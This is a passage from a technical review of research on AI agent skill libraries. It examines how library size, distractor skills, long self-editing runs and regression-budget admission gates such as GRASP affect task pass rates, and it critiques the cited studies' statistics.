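The pooled context overhead is lower than the figure for either model because the mix of runs changes. Haiku accounts for about 52% of the runs with only helpful skills when the library is small, but 31% when it has 202 skills. Sonnet passes more often, so its larger share raises the pooled pass rate and hides some of the decline within each model. Averaging the two models' results, weighted by their number of tasks, gives about 10 points for context overhead and 11 for shadowing.

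A changing mix of tasks could distort the figures for a single model in the same way. With 52 and 102 skills, for instance, Sonnet passed every run in which it opened no skill, probably because those runs came from tasks it could do anyway. The experiment gives good evidence of a loss on the selected tasks, but it doesn't show how much of that loss comes from each effect.

The two models also went wrong in different ways. Haiku opened no skill in 19% of runs with the small library and 66% with the largest, but it opened a distractor in only 5%. Sonnet nearly always opened at least one skill, and it opened a distractor in 14% of runs. The formula counts both changes as shadowing, though only Sonnet's fits the usual description, in which an agent picks the wrong skill.

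The paper's main example of a wrong pick is a task about counting coins in a Super Mario video. The task's author supplied skills for video processing, image editing and object counting, but the agent preferred a skill called video-frame-extraction, whose description seemed a closer match. Song and Wei say this happened in all 26 runs. But the counts elsewhere in the paper are inconsistent. Its list of five such mix-ups in the 202-skill library adds up to 109 runs, while according to its overall shares, only about 44 runs could have involved any distractor.

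### Searching 34,198 public skills

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, studied agents that have to find skills in a large public collection. They gathered 34,198 skills from open-source repositories, after removing duplicates, badly formed files and skills without a permissive licence. Three models, each in its own harness, then attempted 84 SkillsBench tasks three times per condition. These are the pass rates for two of them:

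| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills and distractors, five in all | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Five found by search, curated skills in the collection | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Five found by search, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 20.5% |

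In the search conditions, the agents queried an index and kept five skills. They never had thousands of skill descriptions in their context, so the experiment tests search and selection rather than the effects of a crowded context. Liu and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the collection.

Adding a few distractors cut the share of runs in which Claude loaded every curated skill from 49% to 31%. The distractors came from searching the collection for each task, so they were plausible alternatives. Qwen's pass rate rose slightly in the same comparison, so distractors didn't hurt every model. When Claude searched for skills, even its best search method put only 65.5% of the curated ones among its top five results.

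Qwen and the third model, Kimi K2.5, both scored lower with the curated skills removed than with no skills at all (19.8% against 21.8% for Kimi). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. But each condition had 252 runs, so the drops are about two runs for Qwen and five for Kimi, which could easily be chance. The results do show that the large benefit of the curated skills disappeared when they were removed.

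The same collection helped more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that has no curated skills. Search raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's barely changed. GPT-5.4 rated, from 1 to 5, how well the retrieved skills covered each task. The average was about 4 on Terminal-Bench, but between 3.3 and 3.5 on SkillsBench without the curated skills. Whether a large collection helps seems to depend a good deal on whether it contains skills that fit the task.

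Similarly, letting Claude rewrite the skills it retrieved helped only when the collection included the curated skills. In this condition, Claude first attempted the task with the five retrieved skills, then combined their useful parts into new ones. Its pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the curated skills were in the collection, but went from 38.4% to 37.9% when they were not.

### Larger pools without a loss

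A study led from Princeton and UC San Diego found almost no cost in task success. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave each SkillsBench task a pool of 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 skills, which always contained the skills that the benchmark lists for it. The distractors were random, similar to the listed skills, or dissimilar. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agents ran each task five times per pool. In a separate test, the same agents only named the skills they would use, without doing the task. The table gives the average for the two agents with 5 and with 100 skills:

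| Distractors | Named skills that were correct | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.1% → 69.8% | 31.8% → 41.9% |
| Similar | 53.1% → 43.7% | 41.7% → 39.6% |
| Dissimilar | 78.9% → 77.8% | 35.7% → 36.4% |

Similar descriptions made selection harder than a larger library did. The agents chose more accurately from 100 skills with random distractors than from five with similar distractors. However, they passed about as many tasks with similar distractors as with the others.

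The contrast was even sharper for the skills that agents opened while working. The share that matched the benchmark's list fell from 29.6% to 3.3% as the pools grew, but task success went from 36.4% to 39.3%. A skill counted as used even if the agent only inspected it, so an agent that looks through 20 skills and follows the right one scores only 5% and may lose nothing except time. With 100 skills available, the agents still opened between 54% and 74% of the listed skills, depending on the condition.

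The 10-point rise with random distractors is harder to explain, since unrelated skills shouldn't help. Something other than the usefulness of the added skills probably affected the results, by enough that it could hide a moderate loss.

In other experiments, Jiang, Huang and colleagues studied why skills help. A model compared matched runs and attributed a skill's effect to the procedure it provided (an order of steps, a choice of tools or a set of checks) in 65.7% of cases, and to its supplying missing facts in only 4.5%. If that is right, a related skill could provide much of the same procedure, so opening the "wrong" one needn't cause a failure. This would fit the results with similar distractors, though the study doesn't test it directly.

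The source of a skill mattered more. In all six combinations of agent and benchmark, agents did better with skills written from five successful runs than with no skills, and worse with skills written from five failed runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Codex had a pass rate of 75.5% with skills from successful runs, 51.6% with skills from failed runs and 59.4% without skills. The agents were attempting the same tasks that had produced the runs, so the benefits would probably be smaller on other tasks. Systems that write skills mainly from failures may see similar losses.

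### Why the results differ

All three studies use SkillsBench, but they average over different parts of it. Song and Wei's 88 tasks and two models make 176 task-model pairs, of which they kept 38. If the larger library changed nothing on the other 138, the 21-point loss on those 38 would average about 4.5 points over all the pairs (21 × 38 / 176). Jiang, Huang and colleagues didn't filter their tasks by whether skills helped, and a loss of that size could go unnoticed in results that vary by as much as 10 points.

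Their smallest pool also already contained distractors. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills and found that agents became less likely to open the right skill as the library grew from 1 to 10, with little change after that. In most failures, the agent opened no skill. An experiment that starts with five skills could miss much of this early drop, including the one Liu and colleagues saw with Claude when they added a few distractors.

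That can't explain why Song and Wei saw a further decline from 52 to 202 skills. The model and harness may matter more. Haiku increasingly worked without opening any skill, whereas the Gemini and GPT-5.4 agents went through many and usually found a relevant one. Running Haiku and GPT-5.4 in the same harness, on the same tasks and with the same libraries, would help separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

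The decline is clearer in tests of skill selection alone. In *Single-Agent-Skills*, a 2026 experiment by Li described in the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills*, selection accuracy was 96 to 98% with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The size at which accuracy drops depends on the search method, the length of the descriptions and how much the skills overlap. Lower selection accuracy doesn't translate directly into more failed tasks, as the Princeton and UC San Diego results show.

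Irrelevant skills may do little harm if an agent has learned to ignore them. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) tested a model trained to call skills selectively, first with 18 skills and then with up to 50 more from unrelated fields. Its success rate was 24.2% with the original 18, 25.4% with 20 added and 21.4% with 50 added. The model called none of the 50 added skills, so following an irrelevant skill didn't cause the final drop, which is small enough to be chance.

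A larger library can also improve performance. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) tested libraries with creative briefs in several domains and found that performance rose with library size, levelling off near 200 skills. Its larger libraries covered more of what the tasks required, whereas Song and Wei's agents had the helpful skills from the start and could gain little from additions. *RESOURCE2SKILL* also found that adding up to 100 new skills to one system's library raised the average score by 0.7 points on the standard tasks, but by 21.6 points on tasks chosen because the existing library didn't cover them.

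*SkillOps* (2026) compares libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills, but it also raises the share of degraded skills from 15% to 90% as the libraries grow, so the losses of its weaker systems can't be attributed to size alone.

### Testing a skill inside the library it will join

The video-frame-extraction skill came from two other SkillsBench tasks, whose creators had included it as useful. A gate that tested it alone, or only on those two tasks, could reasonably admit it. The harm appears only if the library also contains the coin-counting skills and the acceptance set includes the coin-counting task. A gate therefore has to test a new skill alongside the rest of the library, with the model and harness that will use them. Otherwise it may also accept a skill that helps when tested alone but that the agent never opens in the full library.

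Testing every combination is impractical, since 202 skills already form 20,301 pairs. A faster approach would be to find the existing skills whose descriptions most resemble the new one's and rerun the tasks that depend on them. The evaluator could first check whether the agent still opens the same skills. If it doesn't, the evaluator could run the whole task to see whether it fails, since agents sometimes succeed with a different skill. This approach would miss the effects of context overhead and of descriptions that change behaviour even when the agent doesn't open the skill, so the gate would still need some unrelated tasks.

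A skill that passed its test in a library of 50 may no longer help in a library of 200, even if its text hasn't changed. A gate might not detect this decline as it happens. In Song and Wei's experiment, growing the library from 52 to 202 skills lowered performance by another 13 points, or less than 0.1 points per added skill on average. An acceptance set of 50 tasks, each run once, can only measure changes in steps of 2 points. If each skill does only a little harm, a gate that compares each candidate only with the previous version could approve all 150 additions. Occasionally comparing the current library with a much older version would make the accumulated loss easier to detect.

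## Long runs in which the library keeps changing

Researchers test whether small harms from successive edits add up by saving copies of the library, called checkpoints, as an agent changes it many times. They have the agent attempt the same held-out tasks with each checkpoint. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), for example, sets these tasks aside before the run begins and turns off all learning while the agent attempts them.

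Testing the library at checkpoints during a run, rather than only at the start and end, can show when a loss appeared, whether it built up slowly or came from a single edit, and whether a later edit repaired it. Scores vary by chance, so the experiment also needs a control agent that does the same tasks but saves nothing.

### A collapse that the final score hides

In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through five passes over 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard academic questions. After every 20 tasks, a method called AHE edited the agent's harness, including its prompts, its tools and the code that connects them. After each pass, they froze the harness and ran all 80 tasks again.

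The agent solved 34 tasks at the start and 43 at the end, with 13 gains and 4 regressions. But after the fourth pass it solved only 6, so at least 28 of the original 34 had regressed. An edit had broken the code that builds the messages sent to the model, and the fifth pass repaired it. Comparing only the first and last versions would miss this failure, and stopping after the fourth pass would have left the agent nearly useless.

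One of the paper's own measures also misses the collapse:

forgetting = max(0, score at start − score at end)

Here it equals zero because the score rose overall, and it would even if all four regressions at the end were real. They may not be, since an unchanged agent with this pass rate could show up to about 20 regressions by chance. The fall from 34 to 6 is far too large to be due to chance.

The broken code belonged to the harness, so this is not an example of a harmful skill. Zheng and colleagues also tested ACE, a method that saves written strategies and works more like a skill library. Compared with the initial agent, ACE's best checkpoint solved two more of 55 new tasks from the same sources and two more of 80 from other fields.

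They also varied how many tasks AHE saw before each edit:

| Tasks per update | Updates completed | New tasks solved at the start | New tasks solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 38.2% | 23.6% |
| 20 | 20 | 40.0% | 49.1% |
| 40 | 10 | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| 80 | 5 | 41.8% | 25.5% |

The run with five updates lost the most, although it should have lost the least if every update did a little harm. Zheng and colleagues suggest that 10 tasks give too little evidence for a good edit and that 80 are too many to analyse at once. But they report one run per setting, and a single faulty edit near the end can determine the result. Another run, on Humanity's Last Exam alone, solved 47.3% of the new tasks after its third pass and none at the end.

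### Runs with the learned state switched off

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, included the control that SEAGym's replay lacks. Their benchmark simulates trading in six kinds of market and gives the agent five chances to update what it has learned. To measure retention, they give the agent two episodes in one kind of market, such as one with a persistent trend, and then three in other kinds. They test it on the first kind after the second update and again after the fifth. Retention loss is the fall in score between these tests, or zero if the score did not fall.

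The evaluation compares each checkpoint with an agent that never learns, and with the same checkpoint when it can't access its saved skills or memories. If blocking access makes no difference, something other than the saved text changed the score.

These are the retention results for the agent that never learns and for five methods that write skills, in the benchmark's own units:

| Method | Cases in which the score fell | Mean loss | Mean loss in the worst 10% of cases |
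|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 23.6% | 0.93 | 7.46 |
| SkillOpt | 20.8% | 1.45 | 12.67 |
| SkillBoost | 21.3% | 0.72 | 5.80 |
| SkillGrad | 24.1% | 0.71 | 5.35 |
| Trace2Skill | 13.4% | 0.45 | 4.32 |
| SkillX | 10.6% | 0.26 | 2.36 |

The control agent never learns, so it has nothing to forget, but its score still fell in almost a quarter of cases. Without this control, all such falls would look like forgetting. Lin and colleagues tested nine methods that carry something over between episodes, and only SkillOpt had a larger mean loss than the control. SkillOpt's standard procedure uses a validation set to accept or reject each candidate, so a gate doesn't rule out large losses.

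Lin and colleagues emphasise that a minority of cases account for most of the loss. For SkillOpt, the worst tenth of cases account for about 87% of it (0.1 × 12.67 / 1.45). But the figure is 81% for the control, an agent that never learns, so the concentration alone is weak evidence about the effect of skills. SkillOpt's worst losses were also much larger than the control's, which is better evidence.

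A method can also forget little because it learned little. SkillX had the smallest losses of the five methods, but blocking its skills lowered its score on new episodes by only 0.09. The drop was 1.24 for SkillBoost, which comes from the same team as the benchmark. SkillOpt scored 0.76 above the control on new episodes similar to those it had learned from and 0.27 below it on less similar ones. Blocking its skill made almost no difference overall. The main results report the effect of blocking skills only for new episodes, so they don't show whether blocking SkillOpt's skill would have undone its retention losses.

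In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues evaluated every candidate on held-out episodes after the gate had made its decision. Requiring an improvement and checking for regressions cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%. But this stricter gate missed a better candidate 16.5% of the time, which never happened when acceptance was open. Validation and held-out results agreed in only about 56% of cases under either rule. The stricter gate did less harm mainly because it accepted fewer updates.

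### A hundred rounds of coding tasks

Five updates are too few to show whether small harms add up. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran their system for 100 rounds. They argue that an unmanaged library fills up with untested skills, that near-duplicates and outdated entries then crowd out the useful ones, and that the agent fails more often without any visible error. They call this library drift and define it as an expected pass rate below that of the same agent without skills.

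The researchers started with 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP+ benchmark and removed about 273 that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in all five trial runs. They used 60 of the remaining tasks for learning and held out 40 others. The model wrote each solution in a single call and could not run the code.

In every round, the agent attempts all 100 tasks. For each, a search by keywords and meaning produces a shortlist of skills, and the model picks one or none. An evidence log records which skill the agent used and whether the attempt passed. After a failure, another model call judges whether the skill helped, hurt, made no difference or did not apply, and labels the type of error. When at least three failures share a label, the system writes a new skill, with a limit of two per round.

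Three rules keep the library in order:

- **Retirement by outcome.** After at least 100 uses, the system retires a skill if its contribution score is −0.10 or lower.
- **A cap.** At most 50 skills can be active. When a new skill would exceed the limit, the one with the lowest score has to go.
- **An authoring guide.** A separate document tells the model how to write skills in a consistent style.

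Before there were any skills, the agent solved 25.8% of the held-out tasks on its first attempt, averaged over three runs. This is the paper's baseline of 0.258 pass@1. In the last ten rounds, the average was 0.584. Zhang and colleagues measure the gain from the first ten rounds to the last ten, which was 0.328, or about 13 of the 40 tasks. To find out which parts mattered, they repeated the runs with one change at a time:

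| Change | Gain in pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None (full system) | +0.328 |
| Never give the agent a skill | +0.002 |
| Always give it the best search match | +0.077 |
| No authoring guide | +0.187 |
| Retire skills sooner and more strictly | −0.019 |
| Don't merge similar error labels | +0.374 |
| Don't skip errors that a skill already covers | +0.363 |
| Raise the cap to 100 | +0.317 |
| Rewrite the guide every ten rounds | +0.372 |

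Repeating the tasks without skills brought almost no gain, so the full system's improvement came from using the skills. By Zhang and colleagues' own figures, the model's option to decline a skill mattered more than the authoring guide, which they call the most valuable component. Removing the option lowered performance by 0.251, and removing the guide lowered it by 0.141. The two filters against duplicates brought no benefit. Doubling the cap left the average about the same but made the results less consistent, with gains ranging from 0.172 to 0.440 across the three runs.

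None of the eight changes removes retirement or the cap altogether, so no library in the experiment grows without limit. The results show that a managed library can keep improving for 100 rounds, but not that an unmanaged one would decline. The only negative result came from strict retirement, which left the library with just two active skills, so it wasn't caused by too much growth. The loss of 0.019 is also less than one task in 40.

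The contribution score also has a flaw:

contribution = (successes − failures) / uses

This score depends only on the pass rate with the skill, so −0.10 means a pass rate of 45%, whatever the agent would have achieved without the skill. The system would therefore retire a skill that raised the pass rate on hard tasks from 20% to 40%, because it would score −0.20, but keep one that lowered the pass rate on easy tasks from 90% to 70%, because it would score +0.40.

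Strict retirement may have emptied the library because its pass-rate threshold was too high. It retired any skill with a pass rate of 50% or less, although the agent passed only about 30% of the tasks without skills, so many useful skills would have been retired even with plenty of evidence. Zhang and colleagues instead blame decisions based on too few uses, since this version could retire a skill after 20 uses.

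The paper also claims to prove that the expected pass rate can't fall more than 0.35 below the rate without skills. The proof wrongly assumes that the contribution score measures the difference from the result without the skill. Even if the guarantee held, it would rule out nothing here, because the pass rate without skills is 0.258 and can't fall by more than that.

As in most of these studies, the published curve is an average, so it doesn't show how many individual tasks regressed. The setup also makes repairs easier than they would be in practice. The same 60 learning tasks return in every round, so when a new skill breaks one of them, the failure soon appears in the log. An agent in real use might not see an old type of task again for months.

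### Defects that no single skill has

A library can develop problems even if every skill works when tested alone. Suppose one skill exports a table with dates stored as text, and another needs date values. Each passes its own tests, but the agent fails when it uses them together.

*SkillOps* calls such faults "skill technical debt" and tries to repair them between tasks. It describes each skill by its preconditions, operation, output, a check on that output, and known failures. It uses these descriptions and the logs to score each skill on how often it succeeds in use, how many near-duplicates it has, how well it fits the skills it connects to, how often it fails, and whether it has a check. It can then merge duplicates, repair or retire skills, add missing checks, or insert an adapter that converts one skill's output into the form another needs. These steps follow fixed rules and need almost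 no model calls.

On ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark of household chores, the complete system succeeded on 79.5% of tasks, 8.8 percentage points more than the best alternative. That margin overstates the effect of maintaining the library, because the complete system also includes its own planner. When other search-based agents used the maintained library, their success rates rose by only 0.68 to 2.90 points.

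The larger comparison is also a poor test of repairing defects. It used a library of 200 skills, and according to the paper's description of the setup, libraries of up to 229 skills contain only curated originals. Only larger libraries include degraded skills, which are damaged copies of real ones, such as outdated duplicates or versions with the wrong interface. The maintenance also works on a ready-made library, so the results don't show how quickly defects build up as an agent adds skills.

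### Size and score can move separately

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, tracked one library as it changed. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on SpreadsheetBench, the library began with five skills and scored 17.5% on the acceptance set. The first pass through the training tasks added five more skills, and the score stayed at 17.5%. In the second pass, the system added two skills and lowered its confidence in others, and the score rose to 30.0% with 11 active skills.

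Hu and colleagues take the first pass as a sign that adding skills is not enough. They may be right, but the same average could also result from several gains and an equal number of regressions. The paper's gate is supposed to keep a candidate only if it improves the score, so it is also unclear why the five skills stayed. On a separate test set, the model scored 36.43% with the final library and 30.0% without skills. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

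Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFlow*, compared library size and results across 11 models. Their benchmark has 166 tasks in 20 families, each with a shared workflow. The agent starts every family without skills and may revise its library after each task. These are four of the results:

| Model | Skills per family | Tasks completed without skills | Tasks completed with its own skills |
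|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.05 | 62.65% | 71.08% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.50 | 28.31% | 34.94% |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 5.45 | 45.18% | 44.58% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 1.10 | 52.41% | 46.39% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few well-revised skills usually work better than many narrow ones. But Opus and Codex kept libraries of almost the same size, and one completed 14 more tasks while the other completed 10 fewer. Qwen-Coder-Next wrote five times as many skills and lost only one task, perhaps because it used a stored skill on just 12% of tasks, compared with 85% for Codex.

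A model's ability to correct a bad skill seems to matter more. In the traces, Zhao and colleagues found that once a wrong instruction entered the library, the agent often repeated the error on later tasks in the same family. A single bad skill that gets past a gate may therefore cause many errors. The benchmark can't measure damage to other kinds of work, though, because the agent discards its library after eight or nine tasks.

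### Comparison with catastrophic forgetting

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) explains that catastrophic forgetting occurs because training on a new task changes the model's weights to suit that task. Zhang and colleagues describe library drift as the equivalent for a model whose weights stay fixed. *DYNA* (2026), which stores new facts outside the model, claims instead that fixed weights inherently protect against catastrophic forgetting.

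An agent with fixed weights can still fail tasks it used to solve when its skill library is on. *DYNA* assumes that there are no such regressions, but this is guaranteed only with the library switched off and the rest of the harness unchanged. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which also uses fixed weights, measures regressions directly.

If the text of an old skill is still in the library, there are three likely reasons why it might stop helping. They call for different tests:

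- **Selection.** The agent no longer finds or opens the old skill, as in skill shadowing. Loading it by hand should restore the lost ability.
- **Dilution.** Context overhead makes the agent perform worse even with the right skill open. Hiding the unrelated skills should help. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they gave Opus 4.6 its full history instead of skills, and it completed only 51.04% of tasks.
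- **Conflict.** A new skill contradicts the old one. Advice to follow a price trend, for example, would lose money in a market where prices soon return to their average. Removing the new skill or narrowing its description should help.

In each case the loss may be reversible without retraining. The SEAGym run went from 6 solved tasks to 43 in one pass after AHE repaired the broken code. Engineers can also undo catastrophic forgetting by restoring saved weights, but they then lose what the network has learned since. With a skill library, they can often remove one entry and keep the rest.

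This advantage disappears if the system overwrites or deletes old skills without saving them. Hu and colleagues warn that a skill that looks useless for the current tasks may be needed after it is gone. Retirement and caps can cause such losses. Zhang and colleagues compare their rules to elastic weight consolidation, a training method that protects old knowledge by discouraging changes to weights that matter for old tasks, but retirement and caps remove old knowledge. Rerunning old tasks before each change is closer to another remedy for catastrophic forgetting, mixing old examples into the new training data.

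An agent with a fixed main model can still forget in the original sense if it uses a second, trainable model to search the library. Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, trained such a model to choose among 34,396 skills. Training on artificial examples improved its results on similar examples but made it worse at finding skills for real requests. Methods that limit changes to the weights, including elastic weight consolidation, prevented this loss. This kind of forgetting can happen while every skill is intact, and removing a recently added skill would not reverse it.

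## Experiments that switch parts of a gate on and off

An admission gate is usually one part of a larger system, so a good final score doesn't show how much the gate contributed. Researchers can measure this with an ablation, in which they switch one part off, repeat the whole training run and compare the results. The most detailed ablations of a gate come from Moll and colleagues, whose system GRASP sets an explicit limit on regressions.

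### How GRASP chooses an edit

After each batch of attempts, GRASP updates the library in six steps:

1. GRASP groups the failures by mechanism. A single failure can form its own group.
2. The skill writer proposes up to four edits, starting with the largest group. Once the library holds ten skills, an edit can add another only if it also removes one.
3. GRASP draws an acceptance set of up to 36 tasks from outside the batch. The agent failed half of them and passed the other half when it attempted them earlier.
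4. The agent attempts these tasks again with the incumbent.
5. The agent attempts the same tasks with each candidate.
6. GRASP admits the best candidate that meets two conditions. If none does, the incumbent stays.

The conditions use two counts. *F* is the number of earlier failures that the agent now passes, and *R* is the number of earlier successes that it now fails. The incumbent's counts are *F*₀ and *R*₀, and those of a candidate *c* are *F*(*c*) and *R*(*c*). GRASP admits a candidate only if it satisfies both of these:

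- net improvement: (*F*(*c*) − *F*₀) − (*R*(*c*) − *R*₀) > 0
- regression budget: *R*(*c*) ≤ *R*₀

Here is an invented example with 18 earlier failures and 18 earlier successes:

| Library | *F* | *R* | Tasks passed | Net improvement | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 3 | 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Candidate A | 8 | 2 | 24 | 5 | Yes |
| Candidate B | 12 | 3 | 27 | 8 | No |

GRASP admits candidate A and rejects candidate B, even though B passes three more tasks, because B has one extra failure among the tasks that passed earlier.

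The net improvement is the increase in the number of tasks passed, so without the regression budget, GRASP would admit any candidate with a higher score on the acceptance set. (The one exception is that a regression caused by a malformed tool call counts double in the net improvement, but not in the budget.)

On MedAgentBench with gpt-oss-120b, the gate accepted only 16% of candidate edits, and it accepted an edit after 64% of batches. An average of 1.3 candidates per batch met the regression budget.

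### Regressions that fit within the budget

The budget limits how many earlier successes can fail, so a candidate can break some tasks if it repairs others. Suppose that, of the tasks solved earlier, the incumbent fails only tasks 1 and 2. A candidate that repairs both but breaks tasks 3 and 4 still has *R* = 2, so the budget allows it despite two regressions compared with the incumbent.

The budget also doesn't cover the other half of the acceptance set, the earlier failures. In the example, the incumbent passes three of these, and a candidate may break all three if it fixes enough others. Candidate A could therefore be admitted with 10 gains and 5 regressions, which means breaking 5 of the 19 tasks that the incumbent passed.

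Comparing the two libraries task by task would close both gaps. *SkillSpec* (2026) counts improvements and regressions separately on the same validation tasks, and commits an edit only if several runs confirm it. SkillBoost, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues tested, requires a higher average score and also limits regressions on individual cases and within groups of cases. A very strict limit can reject a harmless edit because an unreliable task failed by chance (see "Statistical analysis and simulation of gate errors").

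If the agent fails any of the earlier successes with the winning candidate, GRASP's skill writer reads those failed attempts and tries to write a narrower version. One ALFWorld skill, for example, tells the agent to clean an object before putting it away, but only if the task mentions cleaning. A revised skill replaces the original only if it scores higher on the same acceptance tasks and stays within the budget.

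This step may well remove real regressions. But the writer has now read attempts at the tasks used to judge whether the revision is better, so those tasks are no longer an independent test.

### What happens without the gate

Moll and colleagues ran their ablations on MedAgentBench with gpt-oss-120b. They trained each version on 96 tasks in five passes, which gives ten batches, and tested it on 64 other tasks. The ablation results are averages of three runs. The figure for the full system matches the main result, which is an average of five runs.

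| Version | Pass rate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.8% | 5.8 |
| Failures not grouped by mechanism | 84.4% | 3.1 |
| No regression budget | 81.8% | 1.8 |
| Candidates scored on earlier failures only | 80.2% | 13.7 |
| Skills added but never changed or removed | 80.2% | 9.4 |
| Scores ignored, skill writer picks the edit | 70.8% | 14.0 |
| Scores ignored, random choice of edit | 67.2% | 10.2 |
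| No gate, four proposals per batch | 63.5% | 3.9 |
| No gate, one proposal per batch | 40.1% | 11.3 |
| No skills | 40.6% | 3.9 |

The clearest result is that GRASP loses 25 points when it applies all four proposals without a gate. Assuming five runs of the full system and three of the ablation, the rough 95% interval estimated from the spreads is 17 to 34 points.

These experiments give good evidence for testing edits before admission, but much less for checking whether the edits cause regressions. Removing the regression budget lowered the score by 7 points, or four to five of the 64 tasks, with an interval from about 0 to 14. Scoring candidates only on earlier failures lowered it by 8.6 points, but the runs varied so much that this could easily be chance. A gate that never checks the tasks the agent used to pass did almost as well as one that checks them without a strict limit (80.2%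 against 81.8%).

The average scores could also hide a benefit of the budget, if it prevented many regressions but blocked useful edits as well.

Moll and colleagues tested four versions that ignore the gate's scores or have no gate, and only the one with one proposal per batch did no better than having no skills. The other three passed 63.5 to 70.8% of the tasks, compared with 40.6% without skills, and achieved roughly half to 60% of the full system's improvement. The abstract is therefore too broad when it says that skill writing without validation is no better than having no skills.

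It is unclear why the version with one unchecked proposal did so badly. The version that picks one of four proposals at random also applies one unchecked edit per batch, yet it scored 27 points higher. One possible reason is that a single proposal always addresses the largest group of failures, while a random choice among four covers more kinds of failure. Adding the gate to the one-proposal version raised its pass rate to 73.4%, but the standard deviation between runs was 23.1 points.

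In two of the ablations, the agent attempted all the acceptance tasks but GRASP didn't use the scores. Moll and colleagues included these ablations to check that the improvement doesn't come from the extra computation. The result isn't surprising, because unused scores can't change the library. These ablations are more useful for showing what happens when GRASP applies just one of its four proposals without testing it.

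Even the versions without a gate had some protection, because the experiments still used the validation pool to choose which version of the library to keep at the end. A system without this final check could lose more from having no gate.

### The size and independence of the acceptance set

Moll and colleagues also varied the size of the acceptance set. The pass rate was 82.3% with 16 tasks, 88.8% with 36 and 86.5% with 72, and they conclude that 36 tasks are enough. But training uses only 96 tasks, and 48 of them are in the current batch. That leaves 48, so the largest acceptance set probably couldn't have contained 72 different tasks.

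The earlier failures also become scarce as the agent improves. If it passes 85% of the 48 remaining tasks, only about seven failures are left to fill the 18 places, so the gate has fewer tasks on which to test what a new skill fixes.

Another experiment used a batch size of 96, which put every training task in the batch, so the gate presumably had to judge edits on the same tasks that had prompted them. The pass rate was still 87.0%. This doesn't rule out a benefit from keeping the acceptance tasks separate, because there were too few runs to detect a moderate one.

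The skill writer also receives the expected answers to failed tasks, so it could store answers instead of procedures. Moll and colleagues checked 106 learned libraries for this and found 30 values from specific training tasks, all in examples rather than in rules. The only answers to held-out tasks in the libraries were four common medical constants.

### The same gate in five other methods

Moll and colleagues tested whether any learning method would benefit from this gate by adding it to five other methods. Two of them save correction notes, one after each failure and the other after each batch. The other three are ExpeL, which keeps a short list of rules; SkillX, which extracts skills from successful attempts; and Evo-MedAgent, which retrieves past cases and general rules for each task.

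The researchers tested every method on the same kinds of tasks it had trained on, and also on two kinds it had never attempted. This table gives the pass rates without a gate, with a gate and one proposal per update, and with a gate and four proposals:

| Method | Familiar kinds of tasks | New kinds of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Notes after each failure | 41.2 → 45.6 → 49.2% | 16.7 → 17.3 → 15.0% |
| Notes after each batch | 34.4 → 49.4 → 62.2% | 13.0 → 13.7 → 22.0% |
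| ExpeL | 49.1 → 52.2 → 55.9% | 12.0 → 12.0 → 13.3% |
| SkillX | 53.1 → 57.5 → 55.9% | 21.3 → 20.0 → 19.3% |
| Evo-MedAgent | 67.8 → 69.4 → 55.7% | 31.3 → 30.7 → 26.1% |
| GRASP | 40.1 → 73.4 → 88.8% | 27.2 → 50.9 → 56.3% |

With one proposal, all five methods improved on familiar tasks, by 1.6 to 15.0 points. None of these improvements is clearly larger than the variation between runs, though their shared direction is encouraging. The gate made no real difference on new kinds of tasks.

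With four proposals, the method that saves notes after each batch gained another 12.8 points on familiar tasks, while Evo-MedAgent lost 13.7. The others changed by less than 4 points.

A gate can only select for what its acceptance tasks measure, and these tasks were all of familiar kinds. That may be why the other methods did no better on new kinds of tasks, but it doesn't explain why GRASP did. Moll and colleagues argue that the gate works best with a small library that the agent can edit, rather than one that only grows.

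The paper's results cast some doubt on this explanation. ExpeL also has a limited list that it can edit, yet with the gate it scored only 55.9% on familiar tasks and 13.3% on new ones. The version of GRASP that can only add skills still passed 80.2% of the familiar tasks, more than any other gated method. GRASP also differs in how it groups failures and writes skills, which may matter just as much.

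The ExpeL comparison is weak, however, because its proposals rarely differed from one another or from the current rules. Judging by the number of model calls, the gate tested only about one new candidate every three batches, which gave it little chance to improve the library.

### Cost of testing every candidate

The gate accounts for 77% of the model calls in GRASP's training. The agent makes 2.44 calls per task on average, so one run of 36 tasks takes about 88. The skill writer supplies an average of 3.68 different candidates per batch. Running these and the incumbent on all 36 tasks takes 36 × 4.68 × 2.44, or about 411 calls. A whole batch takes 534 calls, compared with 145 for the methods that only save notes.

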